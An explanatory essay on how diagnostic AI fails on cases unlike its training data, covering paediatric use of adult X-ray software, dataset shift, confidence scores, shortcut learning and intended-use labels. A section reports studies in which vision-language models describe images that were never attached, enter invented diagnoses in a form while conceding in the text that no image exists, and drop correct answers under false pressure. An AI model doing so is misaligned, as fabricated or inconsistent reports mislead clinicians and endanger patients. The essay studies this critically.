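# When clinicians use diagnostic AI on cases it was not trained for

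## The problem and the argument behind it

A diagnostic AI model takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a photograph of the skin or a heart tracing, and returns a judgement about disease. Developers build it by giving a learning program thousands of past cases with the answers attached, rather than by writing medical rules. The program adjusts itself until its outputs match those answers. The finished model can be very accurate on patients who resemble the past cases. On other patients its accuracy is unknown, yet it usually returns an answer in the same format and with equally high confidence scores. Researchers and safety bodies have worried for some years that a well-meaning clinician will use a model on a patient it does not fit and believe the result.

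Chest X-rays of children are a clear example. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran Lunit INSIGHT, a commercial program approved only for adults, on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or under at a South Korean hospital. One X-ray was of a four-month-old girl with nothing wrong in her chest. The program marked an area as a nodule and as consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus instead of air, a typical sign of pneumonia) and gave it an abnormality score of 88%. The area was her thymus, a gland behind the breastbone that is large in infants and shrinks with age. A 17-month-old boy in the same study who did have pneumonia scored 91%, so anyone going by the scores alone would have treated both children for pneumonia.

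### How a model learns, and how developers test it

*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the same program trained it on 262,445 frontal chest films of adults (its training data), of which 146,679 were normal and 115,766 abnormal. In training, the program produces an output for a film, compares it with the label a human has given, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to bring its output closer to that label. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. No film in the collection showed an infant's thymus, so training never corrected the program for marking one.

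A model's training distribution is the range and mix of patients, devices, diseases and image types in the cases it was trained on. A case unlike those is an out-of-distribution input.

To test a model, developers hold back some cases during training and try the finished model on them. In *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024) trained a pneumonia model on 32,088 adult chest films from three large collections and tested it on another 14,859 from the same collections. Such a test can show whether a model has merely memorised its training films, but not whether it works on children. The researchers therefore also tested the model on 5,856 films of children aged one to five. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia film above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would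 give an AUC of 0.5. The model reached 0.95 on the held-back adult films and 0.82 on the children's films, so it put about one pair in twenty in the wrong order among adults and nearly one in five among children. All the children's films came from a single centre in Guangzhou, so some of the drop may reflect the hospital rather than the patients' age.

Most tests also report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves alone. In the South Korean study a paediatric radiologist found something abnormal on 347 films. The program marked at least one abnormality correctly on 233 of these, a sensitivity of 67.2%. Of the 1,926 clear films it left 1,755 unmarked, a specificity of 91.1%. (The radiologist could see the program's results while deciding what was true, which may have made the agreement look better than it was.)

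Both figures are averages over a particular group of patients, and here the average is misleading because the error rate differed greatly by age. Shin and colleagues counted 238 wrong results, excluding enlarged hearts, which doctors judge by a different standard in infants. Children aged two or under accounted for 81.5% of these errors. By these counts, the program was wrong on about a quarter of the films in that age group and about 3% of the films of older children.

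A confidence score is the number that a model attaches to its answer. Lunit's program gives each finding a score from 0 to 100 and displays only those above 15, a cut-off that the maker chose for adults. The girl's 88% reflects how strongly her film matched patterns that went with consolidation and nodules in adults, and it may not equal her chance of being ill. Raising the cut-off helps only a little. Agarwal and colleagues found that 44.5 worked best for their 958 children aged 2 to 14. It raised specificity from 82.3% to 92.4% but lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80.0%, and the program would still have displayed the girl's result.

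Missed abnormalities are harder to spot than false alarms because the program displays nothing, just as it should for a healthy child. In the South Korean study, this happened on 85 of the 347 abnormal films.

### The four premises

The argument that clinicians will misuse such models without meaning to runs as follows:

1. A model can answer wrongly and confidently on inputs unlike its training data.
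2. Such inputs reach it in ordinary practice.
3. A clinician without statistical knowledge and a theory of mind of the model cannot recognise them.
4. A clinician who does not recognise them tends to accept the answer.

In psychology, "theory of mind" is a person's ability to work out what someone else perceives and believes. A clinician's theory of mind for an AI model is a working understanding of what input the model receives, what it can do and where it will fail. A clinician with this understanding of Lunit's program would remember, when looking at the infant's film, that the program was trained only on adults.

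All four premises have to hold of the same case before any harm follows. Write U for an unsuitable input, W for a wrong answer, N for a clinician who does not notice the mismatch, and A for acceptance of the answer. The share of all cases that end this way is

P(U) × P(W given U) × P(N given U and W) × P(A given U, W and N).

If any one factor is close to zero, the problem is small even if the others are large. The South Korean study gives a rough estimate of about a quarter for the chance of a wrong answer in one group of patients. It does not show what clinicians do with the answer, because it compared the program's output with a radiologist's reading and did not follow treatment decisions.

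The evidence is strongest for confident error. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, gathered 20 studies that applied adult models to children's images without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance, and the results were worst for children aged two or under. Sensitivity for lung nodules fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children. The studies are not fully independent, since three groups of children appear in more than one of them, and several of the adult figures come from other publications, but the overall decline is hard to dispute. An unfamiliar disease can cause the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues show the film of a ten-year-old with a history of bone cancer in a rib. The program highlighted the right spot, with a score of 73%, but labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule.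 Its ten possible findings do not include bone tumours.

The word "can" in the first premise matters, though, because a model may well give a correct answer on a film from outside its training distribution. Once Shin and colleagues left out enlarged hearts and the youngest children, accuracy reached 96.9%, close to the 97–99% that the maker reports for adults. Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper lists Lunit among its authors' affiliations, measured an AUC of 0.96 in children aged 7 to 14. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues go further and recommend using the scarce supply of children's films to check adult models rather than to train new ones. A rule that barred every child would therefore throw away many correct answers.

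Unsuitable inputs plausibly turn up in practice, but none of these studies has counted them. Laborie and colleagues report that in 2022 the American College of Radiology publicly warned that adult triage tools, which sort films by urgency, could move important findings in children down the queue. They also cite a review of 213 regulated radiology products. Only four were clearly labelled for use in children, and for most the information was missing or unclear, so even a careful clinician who looked for the limit would often not find it.

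The claim about recognition dates back to at least 2019, when Challen asked in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* how clinicians could be confident that a system suits a given patient "without in-depth knowledge of the whole training process". Older decision aids used rules written by experts, and a doctor could ask where a rule came from, but a trained model has no such rules.

However, the premise is too strong as it stands. The radiologist in the South Korean study relied on eleven years of experience and the child's age and clinical data to reject the thymus finding, without needing to understand how the program worked. "Cannot recognise" fits better when clinicians work outside their specialty. Shin and colleagues note that in urgent situations clinicians often have to act on their own reading of a chest film because a radiologist's report is hard to get. The phrase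 also fits mismatches that are not visible on the image, such as a change of scanner.

Challen cites an experiment with heart tracings in which incorrect computer advice swayed clinicians. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement. If that tendency is strong, even a clinician who half-suspects a mismatch may accept the 88%.

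### Where the remedies act

The remedies address different parts of the problem. Developers can reduce a model's confident errors by adding the missing patients to its training data. Laborie and colleagues describe a model that outlines organs on CT scans. In children aged two or under, its overlap with experts' outlines ranged from 0.07 to 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. A version also trained on children's scans scored between 0.79 and 0.97 across all ages. Adding children's scans does not fix the problem for other groups missing from the data.

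An interface that refuses films from patients below the approved age keeps unsuitable inputs from reaching the model (premise 2). A model can also abstain, withholding its answer and leaving the decision to a human, which removes the confident error (premise 1). Neither measure requires the clinician to know anything about the model. A warning that a film looks unlike the training data means the clinician doesn't have to recognize the mismatch unaided (premise 3), but it does no good if the clinician accepts the answer anyway. Training clinicians is also meant to help them recognize such films, and it addresses acceptance (premise 4) to the extent that it makes them more willing to overrule a score. However, it depends entirely on what they remember during a busy shift.

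### Unintended misuse, attacks and ordinary errors

Everything so far concerns people who mean well. *Risk of AI in Healthcare* (Muley, Muzumdar and colleagues, 2023), a review of 39 articles, lists patient harm from AI errors, misuse of tools, and privacy and security problems as separate risks. Cyberattacks on AI systems are a security problem that requires someone who intends harm, and the natural defence is locks and access controls. These would not protect the infant, because a legitimate user would have submitted the film for a legitimate reason.

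A clinician who has read a model's test results can allow for its ordinary errors on familiar cases. A model with a sensitivity of 90% in adults, for example, will miss about one diseased adult in ten. But the clinician can't use those adult results to estimate the risk of a missed diagnosis in the four-month-old.

Muley and colleagues classify dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use, as an AI error, and they list incorrect use separately. The infant's X-ray belongs under both headings. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives a better account because it attributes such mismatches either to insufficient or biased training data or to the inappropriate use of a trained system in an unfamiliar context. The concern here is the second cause, which can produce errors even when developers have built and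 tested the model well.

### The scale in 2026

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the American physicians who answered the question on AI use used at least one kind of tool. The figure in circulation is 81%, which the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), presents as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The survey defines the 81% as "any awareness or use", and it includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Comparing 72% with 38% is therefore fairer, and still shows use nearly doubling in three years.

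Most of this use has little to do with diagnosis. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% of physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, the use relevant to the infant's X-ray, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are self-reported, so they would not include a doctor who does not realise that a result came from an AI tool. In the same survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and 11% of those who had received some described it as "a lot".

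ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and studies patient safety, put AI in diagnosis at the top of its ten patient safety concerns for 2026. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* explains that the list draws on scientific literature, safety events, reported concerns and clients' queries. The ranking is therefore an expert judgement about where danger lies and does not give a rate of injury. ECRI's reasons are close to the four premises. Its *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* warns of incorrect outputs "that appear authoritative" and of clinicians who come to depend on them, and calls for making sure that clinicians understand what the tools can and cannot do. A separate ECRI list, on health technology hazards, ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, also from ECRI, notes that regulators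 do not treat those chatbots as medical devices, which makes them different from a product like Lunit's.

The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI, according to ECRI (2026). The agency has contracted ECRI to track how such devices perform in American hospitals, using twelve months of data from daily use. Hospitals have told ECRI that they lack a consistent way to know whether the AI tools they have installed are working as intended.

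## Inputs outside the training data, and why the model answers anyway

The four-month-old girl's age made her film unlike those used to train Lunit's program. A case can also differ from the training data in its scanner, its disease or the hospital it comes from. A clinician can spot some of these differences on the image, but others can't be detected from any single patient.

### Four kinds of mismatch

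A diagnostic model receives an input x, such as an X-ray film or a set of blood results, and the patient has a true diagnosis y. In the training data, each x and each y occurs with a certain frequency, and each diagnosis has a certain probability given the findings, written P(y | x). Any of these can change once the model is in use.

A new scanner changes the model's input because its X-rays look slightly different, but it doesn't change what a broken hip is. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a hip-fracture model that received only the X-ray image but came to depend heavily on the scanner's make and model and the date of the order. When researchers matched patients so that these variables no longer helped predict a fracture, the model's performance dropped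 significantly. Buying a new scanner could therefore break such a model overnight, and new software can do the same. Finlayson and colleagues also describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care well until the data management software changed and began recording the same measurements slightly differently.

Disease frequency, P(y), can change while each disease looks the same as before (label shift). For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. Some of the gap comes from labelling, since a Mount Sinai film counted as positive even if the radiologist had only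 raised pneumonia as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai films also came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A model trained on such patients was poorly calibrated at NIH, meaning its scores no longer matched how often its answers were right.

The link between signs and disease can change too (concept shift). The best-known medical case is at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a model from the records company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital had to switch the model off because it was raising spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the same group, attributes this to changes in the patient population during the Covid-19 pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial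 sepsis. Fever had been a reasonable sign of bacterial infection, but it was a much poorer one in a hospital receiving Covid patients. The hospital's AI committee, which one of the letter's authors chairs, decided to switch the model off. The spurious alerts had made the problem easier to notice.

The last kind is a disease that was absent from training, which researchers call an open-set problem. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained models to tell melanoma from ordinary moles and then showed them two other conditions: actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth. Neither answer the models could give was correct. The main model was appropriately less confident on both conditions than on moles, but its confidence was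 not statistically different from its confidence on true melanomas. The researchers also trained versions that could decline to answer, but these declined the unfamiliar diseases no more often than they declined melanoma.

### Near and far

Researchers also sort mismatches by how far the input is from the training data. A near out-of-distribution input is the same kind of data from another source, such as a chest X-ray from a different hospital, while a far one is a different kind of data.

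Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested both on three published health models. A skin-lesion model was right on 92% of held-back images from its own collection and 74% of images from another collection of dermatoscopic photographs (close-ups taken through a skin magnifier). These figures are not strictly comparable because the first collection sorted lesions into seven groups and the second into only two. A lung-sound model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on 336 recordings made with a different electronic stethoscope. Random guessing among its four possible answers would have scored about 25%, so the errors must have been systematic, caused either by the model's response to the new instrument or by a mismatch between the two collections' labels.

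The next tests used inputs far from the training data. The skin-lesion model classified every face photograph in a set as a vascular lesion, a growth of blood vessels. It classified pictures of aeroplanes, cats and ships as various skin diseases. The lung-sound model labelled speech and laughter as crackles or wheezes. A third model, which looks for Parkinson's tremor in motion-sensor readings, was right on only 10% of the readings from healthy volunteers who were walking, cycling or standing.

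These were research models, now at least five years old, and the tests show what can go wrong more than how often it does in hospitals today. Inputs very different from the training data are also less worrying, because a clinician is unlikely to treat a vascular lesion when the image shows a face. Inputs that resemble the training data are harder for a clinician to notice, since a chest film from an unfamiliar scanner looks like any other chest film. Software built to flag unfamiliar inputs generally has more trouble with these too.

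### Why a classifier always answers

The skin-lesion model had seven answers to choose from, and "this is a face" was not among them. For each class, a model of this type first computes a raw score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores z into percentages:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here e is about 2.718 and K is the number of classes. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. All the confidence therefore goes to the known classes, whatever the picture shows.

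Suppose a model gives melanoma a raw score of 4 and mole a raw score of 1. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, melanoma receives 54.6 / 57.3, or about 95%. If both scores double, to 8 and 2, melanoma receives 2,981 / 2,988, or about 99.75%. The model's own estimate of its chance of being wrong has fallen from about one in twenty to one in four hundred, without any new information about the patient. In the simplest networks, doubling the value of every pixel doubles the scores.

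Softmax also ignores the overall level of the scores and uses only the gaps between them. Scores of −6 and −9 give the first class 95%, just as scores of 4 and 1 do. An image that fits both classes badly, but one slightly less badly, can therefore look like a clear case.

Chest X-ray programs that look for many findings at once usually score each finding separately, with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of 3 gives 95% and a score of 6 gives 99.75%, so the inflation is the same. The separate scores don't have to sum to one, so every finding can come out low on a strange film. That is better than calling a face a vascular lesion, but a film showing a disease that isn't on the list may look to the user exactly like a healthy one.

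Raw scores can grow large far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that they do in a very common family of networks, those built from units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

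The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a larger and larger number α, which moves it in a straight line away from the origin. A straight line cannot leave one of these regions and come back to it later, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some point the line stays in a single region for good. There the raw score of class k is

z_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed numbers belonging to that region. The gap between the leading class and each rival then grows in proportion to α, exactly as the gap grew when 4 and 1 became 8 and 2, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical v_k in the region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

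Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be from the training data, and Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore tested images of random noise, scaling up the pixel values until the model was 99.9% confident and then forcing them back into the permitted range. Four normally trained models still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images. However, the researchers had built the images to produce that result, and a clinic is unlikely to encounter one.

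Their tests on ordinary unfamiliar pictures are closer to practice, and the results are less dramatic. A model trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 99% on new digits and 82% on handwritten letters, so the score does give some warning, but a weak one. A confidence cut-off low enough to let 95% of the digits through also let through 37% of the letters. For a model trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, a cut-off set in the same way let through 78% of photographs of house numbers.

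The classifier designs that became popular are overconfident far from their training data, but not every design is. Hein and colleagues also prove that an older type of network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from all those examples. Retraining a popular design to be unsure about noise worked very well on noise but rather poorly on inputs closer to the training data. Average confidence on the handwritten letters fell only from 82% to 75%.

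### Shortcuts

A model may also do well in testing by relying on something other than the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues shows in detail how it happens.

A model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals combined, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when each training hospital was tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined score was high partly because the model could tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, without considering the lungs at all, gave an AUC of 0.861.

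A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the films from each of the two hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares per film were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

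To check that disease frequency was the cause, they built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on films from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own films and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is unusually direct evidence because the sets differed by design only in where the pneumonia patients came from. It is also worrying for anyone choosing a product by its published accuracy, since the model with the highest AUC on the hospitals' own films had the lowest AUC in Indiana.

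Some shortcuts have no conceivable medical basis. Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers trained models to "predict" with surprising accuracy, from knee X-rays, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans.

Other shortcuts work at every hospital but are still harmful. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the training data show the tube, so a model may learn to detect tubes instead. It would then pass any test in which treated patients make up much of the test set, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department who need the diagnosis.

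### Can one patient be out of distribution?

A distribution describes a collection of cases, not a single case, so a change in how common a disease is, or in what a sign means, shows up only when someone counts across many patients. For example, a model trained at Mount Sinai has learned from thousands of pneumonia films, many of them presumably similar to a typical pneumonia film from Indiana. The mismatch is that pneumonia films make up 34% of films at Mount Sinai and 1% in Indiana, which nobody could discover by studying the Indiana film. Similarly, nobody could detect a mismatch from the temperature of a feverish patient in Michigan in April 2020, because the number itself was ordinary.

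With infants, new scanners and unseen diseases, the individual case itself differs from the training data, but there is no natural boundary where "outside" begins. The approved age range for Lunit's program starts at 18, though the chests of a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be indistinguishable. Someone has to choose where to draw the line. Park and colleagues set theirs to include 95% of familiar cases, so it classed one familiar case in twenty as unfamiliar.

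Rare diseases cause the opposite difficulty. An adult with an uncommon lung disease, treated at the hospital that supplied the training data, belongs to the training distribution on any definition, yet the data may include only two patients like him, or none. A clinician needs to know whether the model's tested accuracy is based on enough similar cases to be meaningful for the patient, and for this man, as for the infant, it is not.

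### Models trained on much of the web

Newer systems still have this problem. The 2026 review by Laborie and colleagues found mostly poor results in children. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of research up to September 2025, still lists limited generalisation beyond the training data among the major obstacles to replacing physicians.

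The term "out of distribution" is harder to apply to general-purpose models, however. Developers train vision-language models, which accept images and text together, on a large part of the web. It's hard to name a disease that is entirely absent from the training data, and outsiders usually can't check. If "out of distribution" means "about a subject missing from training", the term applies to very little in medicine.

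A model can still face an unfamiliar situation, such as a question about an image that failed to upload. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images without attaching any images. More than 60% of the time on average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt. The researchers suspect that training causes this. During training, a model has to answer questions about images correctly, and if the wording of a question is enough to find the right answer, the model can learn to ignore the image.

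That would be shortcut learning again, with the model relying on wording instead of the metal token, and some of their other results fit this explanation. On six standard tests, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, without the pictures. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on unseen questions from the same test.

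*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, examined what the invented diagnoses depend on. Each prompt falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a description and final diagnosis of a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a "skin mole". Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models had to fill in a form but could leave the diagnosis blank. Vohra collected 11,700 responses from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

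*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the university's own account of the study, reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases and declined in the rest. By the rates in the paper, GPT-5.4 named a disease in about half of its responses, Claude in roughly 4% and Gemini in under 1%, so GPT-5.4 produced around nine-tenths of the invented diagnoses. Every prompt falsely claimed to include an image, so the study can't support the suggestion in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, that almost one in five AI diagnoses could be false or misleading.

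Claude declined every time when asked about a skin mole without any patient details. When the prompt added that the patient was a 65-year-old white man, it answered melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. When the wording changed from "skin mole" to "skin lesion", it declined all 100 times. In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that there was no image but still put melanoma in the form's diagnosis box. A doctor reading the explanation would have seen the warning, but hospital software that copies only the diagnosis box into the record would have passed on a cancer diagnosis based on the patient's age, sex and race.

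A missing image may be an out-of-distribution input in format, but the material behind the answer is very familiar, since melanoma is more common in older white men. Vohra points out that the study cannot separate a prejudice absorbed from the training text from a fair estimate of how common the disease is. Either way, the model had no evidence about this particular mole. It may be more useful to ask whether the model's answer depends on the evidence at all than whether the input is out of distribution, and a tester can check this by removing or swapping the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports such a test on medical models. One of them, trained on images by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards correct answers), made specific claims about the picture in 70% of its responses. In about 61% of those responses, its answer stayed the same whichever image it received.

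A user can't easily detect an answer given without evidence by challenging the model. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) posed 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination, once with the real image and once with a blank one, and then challenged the answers. After a vague expression of doubt, the model changed 62.5% of its answers based on real images and 51.8% of those based on blanks, so the answers without evidence were, if anything, slightly less likely to change. When told falsely that others agreed on a different answer, the model changed its answer more than 94% of the time in both conditions. Nearly all the changes under either kind of pressure were from right to wrong.

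### Errors on familiar inputs, and right answers on unfamiliar ones

Unfamiliar inputs may be the wrong thing to blame, since models also make plenty of mistakes on the cases they were built for. Normal chest X-rays are among the most familiar medical images, yet *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of 15,408 outputs from six vision-language models, found that five of the models reported diseases on normal films with near-perfect confidence.

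Specialised models have the same weakness. Young and colleagues tested a model on several photographs of each of 79 skin lesions, taken in the same setting. For 24 of the lesions, the model's melanoma classification changed from one photograph to another. Rotating a picture, flipping it or adjusting its brightness changed the classification of 16 of 101 lesions, although the model had been trained on pictures altered in these ways. A clinician would still meet errors like these even if they never used the model on children or with new scanners.

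The second half of the objection is that models often cope with unfamiliar inputs. One model that Young and colleagues tested was trained only on dermatoscopic images but did about as well as dermatologists on ordinary photographs. Zech and colleagues tested pneumonia models, each trained at a single hospital, on films from Indiana. The AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.725 for the NIH model and from 0.802 to 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model, but neither drop was significant. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films, so the study could easily have missed a real decline. Even the skin-lesion model that mistook faces for vascular lesions was right on 74% of the near images.

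A model can be wrong and confident on unfamiliar inputs, but it is not always right on familiar inputs or always wrong on unfamiliar ones. The skin-lesion model was wrong on 8% of the images from its own collection, and a clinic could plan around that figure. For a new source of data, the error rate might be 26%, as it was with the second skin collection, or 98%, as it was with the new stethoscope. Park and colleagues could measure these rates only because they had the correct answers to check against.

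## Intended use, and how unsuitable inputs reach a model

A clinician diagnosing a patient has no correct answer to check a model's output against, so they have to go by the model's intended use. Intended use means the patients, inputs and purpose for which the maker or a regulator says the model may be used, and any other use is off-label.

Off-label use can be careful and legal. American clinicians are free to use medical products outside the labelled indication, according to BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software*. Off-label use of medicines is common in the care of children because fewer medicines and dosage forms are licensed for them, according to *Ethical considerations in AI for child health*.

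### Intended use and training data

A maker or regulator decides the intended use, while the training distribution depends on which cases the developer managed to collect, so the two often differ. Lunit trained its chest X-ray program only on adult films, but Agarwal and colleagues report that its European certificate covers patients aged 14 or over. A 15-year-old in Germany is therefore within the intended use but unlike the patients in the training data. In South Korea, where Shin and colleagues give the intended use as 19 or older, the same patient would be outside it, although the program would be just as likely to misread the film.

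The program can also do well on patients its label does not cover. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on 449 children aged 7 to 14, nearly all too young for the European certificate. It correctly left unmarked 90.3% of the films without disease, compared with 74.0% in children aged 2 to 6, and it found about the same share of the diseased films in both groups. But about 43% of the older children's films that it flagged had nothing relevant wrong, so it was still far from reliable enough to use alone.

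Intended use also covers what the user does with the program's answer, which is not part of the training data. Some programs search brain scans for a large vessel occlusion, a blocked artery that is a common cause of stroke, and move suspected cases up the radiologist's queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intends them only for setting that order. In a letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the agency cited information from real-world use and warned that providers may not know this. A doctor who takes an unflagged scan as proof that no artery is blocked is misusing the program, even if the scan closely resembles those in the training data.

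The letter also tells clinicians to check which arteries the maker designed and tested the program for, since the program may not cover all of them. It warns of possible injury and death but gives no number of cases. Besides ignorance, time pressure is a possible cause of any over-reliance. A physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* suggested that it may come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with very little time.

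### Adult tools used on children

Doctors who treat children often have no AI tool made for their patients. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined the intended-use statements of 948 AI devices on the FDA's list as of November 2024. Only 42 specifically covered patients under 18, and five distinct products were exclusively for children. In 10 of the 18 clinical areas, including eye disease and pathology, no device specifically covered children. A paediatrician may therefore have to use a tool made for adults or go without one.

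Knowing a model's intended use should help most when a patient is outside its age range, because a clinician always knows roughly how old the patient is. If the label gives an age limit, a clinician who has read it can decide not to use the model. Judging whether the model would be safe beyond that limit is much harder, because its performance in adults is a poor guide to its performance in children.

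Laborie and colleagues describe a study of two programs that find lung nodules on CT scans. At two false alarms per scan, the first found 95.5% of nodules in adults and the second 83.9%. In children, the first found 53.1% and the second 68.4%, so the program that was better in adults was worse in children. The explanation offered was nodule size, which averaged 5.4 mm in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults. A good paediatric radiologist would know that children's nodules are small, but could hardly have predicted which program would find more of them.

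Other tools in the same review varied widely in how well they worked in children. A semi-automated program detected only 18% of spinal fractures in children, compared with a reported rate of up to 94% in adults. A thyroid ultrasound model had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in children, almost the same as in adults.

*Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* (Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues, 2026) reports another success, with a research model rather than a labelled product. The model diagnoses coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, from images of bowel biopsies. The researchers trained it on 8,421 adults at five British hospitals and tested it on 708 children at two others, one of which used a make of scanner absent from the training data. The AUC was 98.8% in children, hardly different from the 99.1% in adults, even though some earlier work suggests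 that the disease differs biologically between the two groups.

The model missed 17 of the 86 children with coeliac disease when the researchers counted a probability of at least 50% as positive. However, it had given all 17 a probability between 10% and 50%, within a range that the researchers had set aside in advance as uncertain. It missed no cases among the 604 children outside that range. Its confidence scores stayed informative for an unfamiliar group, whereas those of Lunit's program did not for the four-month-old girl.

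How well a product works outside its intended use can even vary between diseases. Shin and colleagues found that Lunit's program caught 98.5% of collapsed lungs in their young patients but only 63.9% of consolidations. A later study by the same group, also in the review by Laborie and colleagues, found that it caught only 50% of collapsed lungs in children aged two or under. A clinician who knew only that the program was "for adults" would not have known which of its findings to trust in younger patients.

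### Images that no clinician chose to send

In many hospitals, routing software selects which images a model receives. Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which attaches a header to each image with labelled fields such as the type of scan, a description of the study and the name of the scanner. The software reads the header and sends the image to every model whose rules the header matches.

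*Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* gives the rule a trial system used to choose scans for its brain tumour model. The scan had to be an MRI, come from one of a set of pilot scanners and have a study description that matched "BRAIN*NAV", where the asterisk stands for any text. The rule had no age limit, so a child's scan that met these conditions would have gone to the model too.

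A rule can just as easily keep children out. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* describes a South Korean hospital that has run Lunit's program on all chest X-rays of patients over 18 since March 2020. Doctors there don't have to remember the age limit for each film, but the rule must be correct to keep children out.

At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, similar rules send scans to 17 models developed by its own staff, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of these models outline organs or process images rather than make diagnoses. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly runs of one model, which traces nerve pathways in the brain, suddenly fell to zero. Someone had changed the wording of a description in the header, so the rule no longer matched the scans.

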